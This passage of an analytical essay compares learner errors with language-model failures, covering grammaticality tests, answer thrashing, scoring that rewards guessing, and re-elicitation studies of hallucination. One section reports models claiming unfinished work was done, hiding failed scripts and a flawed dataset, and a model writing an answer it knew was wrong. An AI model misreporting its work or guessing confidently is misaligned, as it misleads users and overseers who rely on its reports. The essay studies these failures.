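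Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reanalysed the same material by putting each sentence in a minimal pair and comparing the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The models scored at or near 100 per cent on every feature except nested clauses, where people had been right only 47.1 per cent of the time. The size of the difference also helped predict how many people had accepted a sentence, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for two of the models (negative because more people accepted sentences with lower surprisal, meaning those the model gave a higher probability).

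Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. Dentella and colleagues had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical and attributed people's wrong answers to performance. But 43 per cent of people accepted sentences of this kind, which may mean that speakers' grammars differ.

In a reply cited by *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), Leivada, Günther and Dentella argued that applying different standards to people and models overestimates AI performance. This objection counts against the comparison of probabilities, since the people never saw pairs, but it counts less against another test, in which Hu and colleagues gave four models exactly the prompt that people had seen. Two older models still scored near chance, and one of them kept its bias towards "yes". GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 lost the bias and scored higher than the human participants,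 even by the original answer key.

The older models show the same gap between answers and probabilities that Hu and Levy found. Ziv and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of models, say that large-scale prompting of this kind is hard to interpret and may not reveal any internal notion of correctness. This objection also weakens Katzir's own 2023 evidence, which came from asking ChatGPT.

The sceptics have since tested a thinking model. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked o3-mini, set to its highest level of effort, to judge 16 sentences. It caught all 11 ungrammatical sentences but wrongly rejected three of the five grammatical ones, so this time the bias was towards "no". The sample is tiny, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, and one of the rejected sentences, "Jimmy expected himself to win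 Saul", is acceptable only if Saul is some kind of prize. The model's other failures are more informative. For example, when the researchers asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it produced a strange but grammatical one.

### Letter puzzles with a new alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell replied in 2024 with puzzles that use a rearranged alphabet. If the new order begins G, Q, B, T, X, M and GQB changes to GQX, then QBT should change to QBM. The models did worse on these puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

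Webb and colleagues answered that a rearranged alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly unless they can run a computer program. On this account, the models fail at counting rather than at analogy. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. They note that people also have to keep track of how many places to move, but can look back at the new alphabet as they go.

Both sides accept that performance falls but disagree about what this shows. Lewis and Mitchell's argument is strongest if analogy means applying a familiar relation in an unfamiliar setting, because a solver who only remembers that Q comes two letters after O has not grasped the relation. But even then, a model could grasp the relation and miscount. Numbering the letters for the model would help separate these explanations. If it still failed when it didn't have to count, the case for a missing ability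 would be much stronger.

### Errors that stop improving

Corder expected a learner's transitional competence to keep developing. In 1972 the linguist Larry Selinker drew attention to errors that persist in a learner's language however much teaching the learner receives, and called this fossilisation. Such an error is a clear example of a competence failure because it is systematic and remains after many chances to correct it.

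Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, looked for something similar in a model's training. They trained a small model, OPT, on 100 million words and tested it repeatedly along the way on 67 classes of grammatical contrast, each with 1,000 minimal pairs. Their measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model finds the words of a sentence more predictable on average:

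perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | earlier words))

The model should give the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity. In 34 classes, its average preference was right both early and late in training, and in nine it went from wrong to right. In the other 24 it was wrong in both periods, although in one of these it was right by the end. No class went from right to wrong. Most of the preferences that lasted, right or wrong, seem to have formed by about step 7,000 of 30,800.

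Manna and colleagues suspect that the model at first learns little more than which words tend to follow each other. "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not. But in a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. If this leads the model to prefer the wrong sentence early on, the evidence for the right one, which depends on words further apart, may be too weak to reverse the preference.

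Manna and colleagues set aside ten of the 24 classes, five because the model barely distinguished the sentences and five because the test pairs were poor. One poor pair set "Robert has saluted" against "Robert has gone to", and "gone to" is far more common. They judged by eye that 12 of the remaining 14 classes fitted the explanation, but had not yet built the word-pair model that would test this properly.

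In all 30 of the early-success classes they considered clear enough to judge, common word pairs happened to favour the grammatical sentence, so the model could have preferred it without learning the rule. This supports the sceptics' second argument and weakens minimal pairs as evidence of competence, at least for small models early in training.

The comparison with fossilisation is limited because Selinker's learners kept making errors despite continued teaching, whereas OPT was trained on a limited amount of text and nobody corrected it. GPT-2, which had much more training, did quite well on the same set of contrasts, though not as well as people. Many of OPT's errors may therefore be gaps that more training would close.

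## The view that many wrong answers are habits learned in training

Habits that developers train into a model by rewarding the wrong answers fit neither of Corder's categories. They recur like errors, but as with mistakes, the model already has the knowledge and skill to answer correctly.

The blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* illustrates the idea with an imaginary military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may aim well but have learned to shoot anyone in a hat, because every soldier in its training data wore one and no civilian did. The post calls a drone that has learned the wrong goal "misaligned", and argues that many apparently stupid mistakes by AI systems come from misalignment rather than inability. A commenter objected that this definition is so loose that any faulty program would count as misaligned.

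### A test of whether a model could have done better

OpenAI researchers had already proposed a stricter definition when they tested Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) defines a model as misaligned if it can produce A and can tell when users want A and when they want B, but still produces B when the user would prefer A.

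A model can have capability A without displaying it. Researchers can show that the capability is there by eliciting it with a better prompt, or with further training on far less data than pretraining used, provided the method does not teach the model A. They can also show that the model succeeds at another task that requires A.

This definition leaves out ordinary incompetence, including some of the blog post's cases. The post mentions a coding model that recorded the right answers to a test in one voice and the wrong answers in another, and concedes that a model may not understand why nobody would want that. A model that doesn't understand this fails the second condition, so its mistake is a competence failure.

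Chen and colleagues tested Codex models of several sizes on 158 short programming tasks. Before each task, the prompt showed three solved examples, either all correct or all with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. The models wrote worse code after the buggy examples. Telling the models to write correct code even if the earlier code was buggy helped only a little.

The models wrote fewer bugs after correct examples, so lack of skill does not explain the extra bugs they wrote after buggy ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra bugs to pretraining, because it trains a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and buggy code usually continues with more buggy code. The gap also widened in larger, more capable models, where lack of skill should matter less.

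The buggy prompts may have been so unusual that they confused the models and left them unable to write good code. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, since the training data contained plenty of similar bugs. Their evidence for the second condition is thinner, because they assumed without testing that further training could easily teach a model to detect the instruction to write correct code. Codex is long out of date, but researchers can apply the two conditions to any model.

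### A wrong answer in the answer key

Training can reward a wrong answer directly if the answer key contains a mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a problem about the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24 cm², but the key gave 48, so the model had earned a higher reward for answering 48. In its thinking, the model repeatedly calculated 24, wrote 48, and commented that it kept writing 48 by accident. It finally derived 24 again, but gave 48 as its answer. Anthropic calls this switching between two answers "answer thrashing" and often saw it on training problems with a wrong key.

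Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and traced the 48 to a feature, a recurring pattern that promotes a particular output. This feature was already active while the model was reading the problem, so the model had apparently memorised the wrong answer and recalled it before calculating anything.

Few cases meet the two conditions of the Codex test so clearly, because the model worked out the right answer and wrote that it was right. A self-correction test would misclassify this case as an error rather than a mistake, because the model noticed the problem without prompting but still could not stop.

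The case is also narrow. A memorised answer to one problem is more like the memorised sums that disrupted Nanda's small network than a general way of answering questions. Anthropic saw no such episodes when people used the model for ordinary work before its release. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page summarising Anthropic's later findings, reports them in about 0.01 per cent of transcripts, and about 70 per cent less often in the newer Claude Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6.

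### Why models guess

Guessing is a much more common habit. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one by one, and it learns them badly when they seldom appear in the training data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in that data appear just once, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Gaps in knowledge cause these errors, but they do not explain why a model still names a date after further training, when it could say "I don't know".

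Kalai and colleagues attribute models' habit of guessing to how tests are scored. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score. Suppose a test asks for 3,650 birthdays that a model does not know. By guessing, the model can expect to earn about 10 points and make about 3,640 false statements. If it answers "I don't know" every time, it scores zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives some, but may still rank it below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

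OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of this research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show the models' scores under different rules.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score out of 100, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
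| Score with one point off per wrong answer | −51 | −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher only if wrong answers are not penalized. The newer model was right on 46 per cent of the questions it attempted, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini, so it had some success in choosing which questions to skip.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, in their instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

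*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 40 per cent sure can expect 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points and should say "I don't know". At 80 per cent it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer.

On this account, a made-up birthday involves two failures. The model lacks the date, which is a knowledge gap, and it presents a guess as an answer, which may be a trained habit. The Codex test depends on whether the model can detect that it lacks the answer, since any chatbot can write "I don't know". GPT-4 seems to have had some of this ability. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities it gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and afterwards they matched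 less well. One would expect this decline if later training had taught the model to overstate its confidence, although picking from four options is very different from recalling a date.

The mathematics proves that guessing raises a model's expected score, but not that any particular model guesses for this reason. OpenAI notes that tests do not directly cause made-up answers, but influence which models developers build and release. The two models in the table also differ in many ways besides how OpenAI scored them. The behaviour has continued in models released after 2025. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often.

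### Work that only looks finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt described a habit that test scores are less likely to reveal. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult jobs with little supervision, the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems, especially when the results were hard to check. Yet when Greenblatt asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically said immediately that they had not.

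In one case, a model ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt later found that the machines did not work properly and asked about it, the model readily explained that the script had failed.

In another case, Greenblatt wanted a set of questions that take more than one step to answer, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The model's questions gave away the intermediate answer, which in this example would mean naming the director. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model presented a neat sample without comment, but it immediately pointed out the flaw when asked whether there were any issues.

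Opus 4.5 also had to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. The model described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, and did not acknowledge until Greenblatt asked that it had not made the conversion.

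Greenblatt suspects that the cause is reinforcement learning on work that is hard to grade. If a grader cannot easily tell whether a job is complete, a polished report may score as well as a finished job, and a model may score higher by skipping a tricky step than by trying it and visibly failing. Greenblatt compares the models' behaviour to motivated reasoning in people and does not think they were deliberately sabotaging the work.

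This is one user's experience, reported mostly without counts, and the tasks were at the limit of what the models could manage. Greenblatt says such use probably makes the problem more common and easier to see. Anthropic's tests found a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6. Greenblatt is also unsure how many of the examples, including failures to point out obvious flaws like the one in the dataset, reflect limited ability. Greenblatt is more confident of misalignment when a model cheats and doesn't mention it.

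### What an error count leaves out

If a model skips a step, there may be no wrong answer to count. Error analysts had the same problem with language learners. In Schachter's *An Error in Error Analysis* (1974), Chinese and Japanese speakers avoided relative clauses, so their error counts did not show the difficulty Schachter had expected from comparing the languages. *Error Analysis and Transformational Linguistics* (1982) quotes a later comment by Schachter and Celce-Murcia, who compared studying only a learner's errors to describing a code of manners from observed breaches of it.

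Researchers can also count omissions. In *Errors, avoidance, and L1 transfer in English relative clauses*, Bahar, Kunter and Kos (2026) had 45 Kurdish speakers translate sentences into English. On clauses such as "the man who the dog saw", the learners got 30.0 per cent wrong and left 23.1 per cent blank. Counting only the errors would have missed more than two-fifths of the failures.

But a learner may leave a blank because they knew the form and avoided it, never learned it, or ran out of time. Kamimoto, Shimura and Kellerman (1992) argue in *A second language classic reconsidered* that Schachter's figures neither prove nor disprove avoidance, and that to establish it, researchers must also find out how well the learners already know the form. Under the Codex test, anyone who says that a model could have done better must likewise find out whether it had the ability.

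What learners and models leave out also depends on the penalty for leaving it out. A learner writing a free composition can avoid a difficult clause without penalty, but a model that declines to answer a test question gives up a possible point, which encourages guessing. If Greenblatt is right about grading, it also encourages the same model to leave out a step that nobody will check.

### How to rule out plain inability

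Greenblatt's models may have lacked the skill to keep track of every instruction during a long job. A direct question makes this easier because it specifies what to look for. The failed script's error messages were probably still in the text available to the model, but it may not have recognized their importance until Greenblatt asked, in which case its reply was a new discovery rather than an admission of something it had already recognized.

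The timing of the omissions fits both explanations. They tended to come late in a job, when the model had used up much of its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account. Its work may get worse as the text grows, or it may have learned to finish early because running out of room reduced its reward in training. Greenblatt's remedies, splitting the job into smaller tasks and having another model review the work, mostly fixed the problem, but they would help whether the model had limited ability or bad habits.

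A useful check would be to ask the same question about work that a model has completed properly. Greenblatt noticed that asking a model to look for issues sometimes led it to assume that there was one, and once it kept asking where the problem was when none existed. If models also "admit" to leaving things out of complete work, their admissions are poor evidence that they knew about real omissions.

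Researchers could also compare tasks that are equally difficult but differ in how easy they are to check. Inability should cause more failures on harder tasks, whereas a habit learned from weak grading should cause more on tasks that are hard to check. Everyday use doesn't separate the two explanations well, because the hardest jobs are often also the hardest to grade. Greenblatt gives about a 70 per cent chance that these problems will be greatly reduced within a year on jobs that are similarly demanding for the models of the day, but expects similar behaviour to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge. That pattern would favour the habit explanation only if models did better on equally difficult work that is easy to check.

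The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, and penalise only one of them for wrong guesses and undisclosed omissions. If the penalised copy guessed less and reported more of its omissions, but was no better at the tasks, the difference would be due to the scoring. If it also became better at the tasks, the training might have taught it a skill it had lacked.

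## Does one right answer show that the model knows?

If a model answers a question wrongly but gets it right when someone rewords it, the right answer does not by itself show that the model already knew and merely slipped. That conclusion depends on two doubtful assumptions: that the right answer was not a lucky guess, and that a model either knows something or does not.

### Competence that varies with the task

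Linguists have argued over the first assumption since at least the 1980s, when Elaine Tarone described learners as having a range of styles in their new language. They use a careful style when they focus on grammar and a casual one, the "vernacular", when they think mainly about what they want to say. Correct forms can appear first in the careful style and spread to the vernacular later. Until then, a learner has the right form in one style but not in another, so whether the learner "knows" it depends on the task.

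In a 1985 study, Tarone found that learners' accuracy on some grammatical forms varied systematically from task to task. Learners given more than two tasks used more than two styles, which suggests a gradual scale from careless to careful speech rather than a switch between the two. They were not always most accurate in their most careful style, and in some cases did much better in spontaneous conversation than on a written grammar test.

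Hulstijn (1989), in *A Cognitive View on Interlanguage Variability*, found it unsurprising that accuracy varies with attention, since people who have some knowledge of how to do something well do it better when they concentrate. For any form, a learner may have the knowledge and use it automatically, have it but need time to use it, or lack it. Only forms that are not yet automatic should vary with style. On this account, a learner's knowledge can stay the same between tasks while the time and attention available to use it change.

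Hulstijn had 32 learners of Dutch retell stories aloud. Dutch puts the verb at the end of a subordinate clause, as in "I believe that David a bike has". The learners got this right 36 per cent of the time when hurried and concentrating on content, and 59 per cent when they had plenty of time and were concentrating on grammar. Learners who could not state the rule correctly improved as much as those who could. But Hulstijn had picked learners who applied the rules inconsistently. Only about one candidate in four had scored between 10 and 90 per cent on both of the study's word-order rules, so the results show how much accuracy can change, but not how much it usually does.

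Attention alone cannot explain why some of Tarone's learners did better in conversation than on a grammar test. In conversation they may have chosen sentences they found easy, which a test does not allow, or the test may have required a separate skill. Hulstijn's account is still simpler, because it explains most of the variation without assuming that competence changes with the task. But it does not draw a sharp line between knowing and not knowing a rule, since neither description fits a learner who has the rule but applies it about half the time very well.

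### Ability as reliable success

Philosophers have long analysed abilities in terms of what someone would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to language models. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They keep the distinction between competence and performance, but their account doesn't draw a sharp line either, because reliability comes in degrees.

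Their full definition requires the model to succeed under some set of conditions, such as a form of prompt and a method of sampling, and to do so reliably across many questions of the same kind. The only outputs that count are those best explained as attempts at the task.

Each part of the definition deals with a different problem. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries doesn't lose the ability when the lighting is bad, so failure under poor conditions should not count against a model. A program that produces tokens at random will occasionally answer any question correctly, yet it has almost no abilities, so the definition requires reliability. The third part rules out coincidences, such as when someone tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing the addition.

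"Trying" here describes a model's behavior and implies nothing about its intentions. To test whether a model is attempting addition, an evaluator changes a number in the problem, such as 23 to 24, and checks that the answer changes. The evaluator then replaces the plus sign with the word "plus" and checks that the answer stays the same. Evaluators discard outputs that fail these checks and measure success on the rest.

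Harding and Sharadin discuss a difficult case for their account, a hypothetical model trained so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt can get it to attempt any. The model might still succeed if it tried, in which case it can produce hate speech by their definition, although most people would say that training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest adding a condition that some action that would lead to success must be practically available to the model. They measure availability by how probable the action is, so the condition adds another matter of degree.

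The definition could also let an evaluator excuse wrong answers too easily by claiming the model wasn't trying. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by deciding in advance what counts as an attempt. They also warn against crediting a model with an ability if it tries on only a narrow range of questions.

Their account suits skills better than single facts. Someone who has memorised which vases are forgeries cannot necessarily detect a new one, so memorisation counts against having the skill. But knowing the year Marie Curie was born just means having learned it. There is also no range of similar questions on which to measure reliability, so a researcher has to repeat or reword the same one.

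Several recent papers on machine learning also define ability by success across many attempts. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance over many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even after small rewordings. A capability is "latent" if prompting or a change to the model's internal activity can bring it out, and "absent" if only training can supply it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's chance of success into those it can practically never solve, those it solves reliably, and an unstable region in between. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a single failed item does not establish what went wrong, because the wording may have been ambiguous or the grading program may have misread the answer.

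Such definitions let researchers answer whether a model can do a task, but someone has to choose the threshold. If researchers lower it from 80 to 60 per cent, the model counts as having more abilities even though its weights haven't changed. Harding and Sharadin accept that the right threshold depends on the ability. One success in a thousand attempts would be a poor result in arithmetic, but the same rate could be alarming if the task is to produce instructions that help someone cause harm.

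### Six answers to the same question

In a re-elicitation test, researchers ask a model the same question again in equivalent ways to see whether it gives a right answer. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, used an early version to separate wrong answers due to ignorance from those a model gives despite knowing the right answer. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, small by today's standards, on two large collections of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

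The researchers first tested what each model knew. After three solved examples, the model answered each question six times, once by taking the highest-scoring token at every step and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six responses contained the correct answer and as unknown if none did.

Simhi and colleagues regard knowledge as a spectrum and studied only its two ends. They left out questions that a model answered correctly between one and five times, because the cause of a wrong answer is harder to establish there. Only about 5 per cent of questions fell in this middle group. The sorting was fairly stable. When the researchers varied the temperature, the number of samples and other settings, the labels agreed more than 92 per cent of the time on average, but only about 80 per cent when the prompt contained no solved examples.

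The middle group is small partly because of the method, so it is weaker evidence for a sharp line than it appears. At a low temperature, repeated samples tend to agree whether or not the model has learned the fact. If a model is choosing between two oceans and gives the right one a score only 1 point higher, it will pick that ocean 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5. All six of its answers would then be right about 47 per cent of the time, which would make a mild preference look like firm knowledge.

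Next, Simhi and colleagues asked the known questions again in four other settings. One prompt included an instruction to be accurate. Another was a request for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous student or a bartender. A third, with deliberate typing errors, described a weak student called Bob who needed only half marks to pass. The last began with three false answers to other questions, for example that hydrogen's symbol stands for helium. The table shows the lowest and highest error rates on known questions among the three models.

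| Setting | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Request from a character | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Story about Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three false answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

The full range is 4 to 24 per cent, but it narrows to 4 to 14 per cent without the prompts that contained false answers. Mistral correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under the original prompt but moved it to the Pacific when told to be accurate.

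Some of these changes may have causes other than the new wording. The instruction to be accurate came with one solved example instead of three. The researchers also limited the models to five tokens and looked for an exact match, so a right answer after a chatty opening could have counted as wrong. But these details are unlikely to explain every flip. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain the flips either, because among questions that two models both knew, the sets they got wrong overlapped by only 10 to 36 per cent.

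Finally, Simhi and colleagues tried to fix the wrong answers by adding an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of wrong answers to known questions, depending on the model and setting, but only 0.8 to 3.2 per cent of wrong answers to unknown questions. They think the few successes on unknown questions came from facts that their test had wrongly counted as unknown.

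The gap in repair rates is partly a result of how the researchers selected the known questions. The models had answered each one correctly six times out of six, so a small change to the prompt had a good chance of restoring the answer. More surprisingly, the instruction left about three-quarters or more of the slips uncorrected in most settings, so a wrong answer that persists after one new prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

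### Thirty ways of asking

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, vary the wording and include the intermediate cases. They also reviewed 91 papers on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes with confidence. About 15 per cent of the papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but most of those had not tested whether a different phrasing, instruction or sampling method would remove the error.

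Their own test starts with a question that a model has answered incorrectly. They ask the model this question again in 30 paraphrases, combined with several instructions and five ways of choosing tokens. AI tools wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked that these kept the meaning and gave no hints. They then give each question one of three labels.

If any attempt produces the right answer, the original mistake is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from an experiment in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If no attempt is right but at least one expresses uncertainty, the mistake is labelled "expressed uncertainty". If every attempt is confident and wrong, the mistake is a "confabulation", a medical term for false memories that fill a gap.

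The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions that OpenAI used to compare its models. They labelled the answers twice, once with instructions that asked only for an answer and once with instructions that also invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The shares in the table come from labels based on ten variants of each question, not all 30. The repair rate is the percentage of flagged wrong answers that were corrected, averaged over seven methods that use signs of uncertainty to flag wrong answers.

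| | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, answer only | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| Share, "I don't know" allowed | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Repaired, answer only | 29.5% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Repaired, "I don't know" allowed | 30.4% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

The invitation to admit uncertainty turned most of the confabulations into expressed uncertainty but hardly changed the share of semantic illusions. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that models guess partly because nothing encourages them to admit uncertainty. However, a single "I don't know" is enough for the "expressed uncertainty" label, even if all the model's other answers were confident and wrong. To show that a model recognised a gap in its knowledge, researchers would also need to know how often it says "I don't know" to questions it can answer.

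The remaining confabulations were hard to detect as well as to correct. The seven methods missed about half of them when the model had been free to admit uncertainty. Methods that supply outside information corrected more confabulations, about 20 per cent, but they too worked better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the added information contains the missing fact.

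The researchers describe the confabulation rate as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model cannot reach. If they test more paraphrases, a question moves from confabulation to semantic illusion once a right answer appears, and it cannot move back after that. The true share of unreachable knowledge may therefore be lower than 36 per cent but not higher, provided that a right answer always shows that the model had the knowledge.

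Even a genuine confabulation does not show that the fact is missing from the weights. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of someone who has a correct map but reliably gets lost because they hold it the wrong way round. A model might similarly store a fact but consistently fail to use it.

### What repair rates can't settle

Both studies found that wrong answers are easier to correct if the model has already shown that it can answer correctly. This is useful for choosing a remedy, but it doesn't show that there are two distinct kinds of failure, because Tarone's gradual scale would lead to the same result. If a model has a 15 per cent chance of getting a question right, a better prompt may well raise it, but a better prompt is less likely to help if the chance is close to zero.

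Kim and colleagues consider whether their result was true by definition, since only semantic illusions had responded to rewording. They point out that the repair methods received only the original question, and that methods involving no rewording showed the same gap. This answers the objection, but questions could still lie on a single scale, where those the model is more likely to answer correctly are also easier to repair.

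The spread of success rates across questions would be better evidence. If knowledge is all or nothing, most questions should have success rates near zero or near 100 per cent, whereas if it is a matter of degree, many should fall between. Simhi and colleagues found few questions in the middle. In Kim and colleagues' study, the median semantic illusion had a success rate of 17 per cent for Gemma and 13 per cent for Llama, or about five and four right answers respectively in 30 paraphrases.

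These low rates are partly due to selection, because Kim and colleagues began with questions that the model had got wrong. But both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions from TriviaQA, so differences in models and questions cannot account for the whole gap. Resampling a fixed prompt at a low temperature tends to repeat the most likely answer, while rewording the prompt can change it. The number of questions that a model seems to answer correctly only some of the time therefore depends on the test method.

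The low rates also make "semantic illusion" an awkward substitute for "performance slip". Linguists apply a frequency test to learners, under which a form that is wrong five times out of six is an error, not a mistake, but Kim and colleagues would classify the same pattern as accessible knowledge.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

A right answer can also come from a model that doesn't know. In educational testing, a common way of handling this is to assume that a student either knows an answer or does not, and to allow for accidents in both directions. A slip is a wrong answer from a student who knows, and a guess is a right answer from one who does not. The chance of a right answer is then

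P(right) = P(knows) × (1 − slip) + (1 − P(knows)) × guess

Suppose a model knows half the answers on a test, slips on 10 per cent of those, and guesses correctly on 3 per cent of the rest. It will get 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 46.5 per cent right. Of those 46.5 points, 45 come from answers it knows, so if the model answers a question correctly on its only try, there is about a 97 per cent chance that it knew the answer. On a multiple-choice test with four options, where a blind guess succeeds 25 per cent of the time, that chance drops to about 78 per cent.

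A re-elicitation test is different because it gives the model many chances to be right. If each guess has a 3 per cent chance of being right and the guesses are independent, the chance that 30 guesses are all wrong is 0.97³⁰, or about 40 per cent. A model that knows nothing about the answer therefore has about a 60 per cent chance of guessing it at least once, and one correct answer is enough for the error to count as a semantic illusion.

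Under the same assumptions, that one right answer is weak evidence that the model knows. The chance that it knows starts at 50 per cent. A wrong first answer lowers this to about 9 per cent, because a model that knows slips only 10 per cent of the time. At least one right answer in the next 30 tries then raises it to only about 15 per cent. If models that know slip 60 per cent of the time, the final figure is about 51 per cent. The conclusion depends heavily on the slip rate, which is one of the things researchers hope to learn from the test.

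A stricter rule would be to ask each question eight times and require at least five right answers. If a model were guessing independently, with a 3 per cent chance of being right each time, it would pass on only about one question in a million. But the rule would also fail a model that knows a fact and recalls it only occasionally.

When a model guesses an unknown fact correctly even once, that fact leaves the confabulation group, so the confabulation rate can understate missing knowledge as well as overstate it. The rate remains an upper bound only if "accessible" means just that the model produced the right answer at least once. Kim and colleagues define it in roughly this way and say that outside tests cannot verify what knowledge a model possesses. They also found that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable on average, which rules out accidental hints but not lucky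 guesses.

Even so, steady guessing with a 3 per cent chance of success does not fit Kim and colleagues' results well. It would produce at least one correct answer on 26 per cent of unknown questions after ten tries and on 60 per cent after 30. They instead found that the movement from confabulation to semantic illusion levelled off, and that about ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30. Steady guessing would also produce four or more correct answers in 30 tries only about 1 per cent of the time, yet the typical semantic illusion had about four.

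However, guess rates vary from question to question. A model that picks one of five oceans at random is right 20 per cent of the time, which is higher than the median success rate for semantic illusions. It would almost certainly name the right ocean at least once in 30 tries. A success rate of 15 per cent on a single question could therefore mean that the model knows the fact but usually fails to produce it, or that it doesn't know the fact but can guess it fairly easily.

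Researchers therefore need a separate estimate of how often the model guesses right. They could ask similar questions about things the model cannot have learned, such as events after its training data ends, and count its correct answers. They could also look at the wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer, the Indian Ocean, six times in 30 and names the Atlantic just as often, its right answers are weak evidence that it knows. If the wrong answers are scattered and only the right one recurs, the model more likely knows it.

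### When the guesses are not independent

These calculations treat every try as independent, but all the tries come from the same weights, and all the paraphrases contain much the same clues. A model that has never come across a little-known footballer with an Italian name may answer "Rome" every time it is asked where the player was born. If the player was born in Rome, the model will be right 30 times out of 30 without having learned the fact.

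The next table compares three ways a model could guess. In each, its guesses are right 3 per cent of the time on average across all the questions it cannot answer.

| How the model guesses | At least 1 right in 30 | At least 5 right in 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with a 3% chance on every try | 60% | About 1 in a million |
| With a 30% chance per try on one question in ten, and no chance on the others | 10% | 0.6% |
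| With the same answer every time, which is right for 3% of questions | 3% | 3% |

When a model's guesses depend on each other, the lenient rule wrongly credits it with knowledge less often, and the strict rule does so much more often. If guesses are independent, the lenient rule credits the model with knowing 60 per cent of the facts it doesn't know, and the strict rule with almost none. If the model repeats one guess, both rules wrongly credit it with 3 per cent of those facts. For the strict rule, that is more than 20,000 times the error rate with independent guesses.

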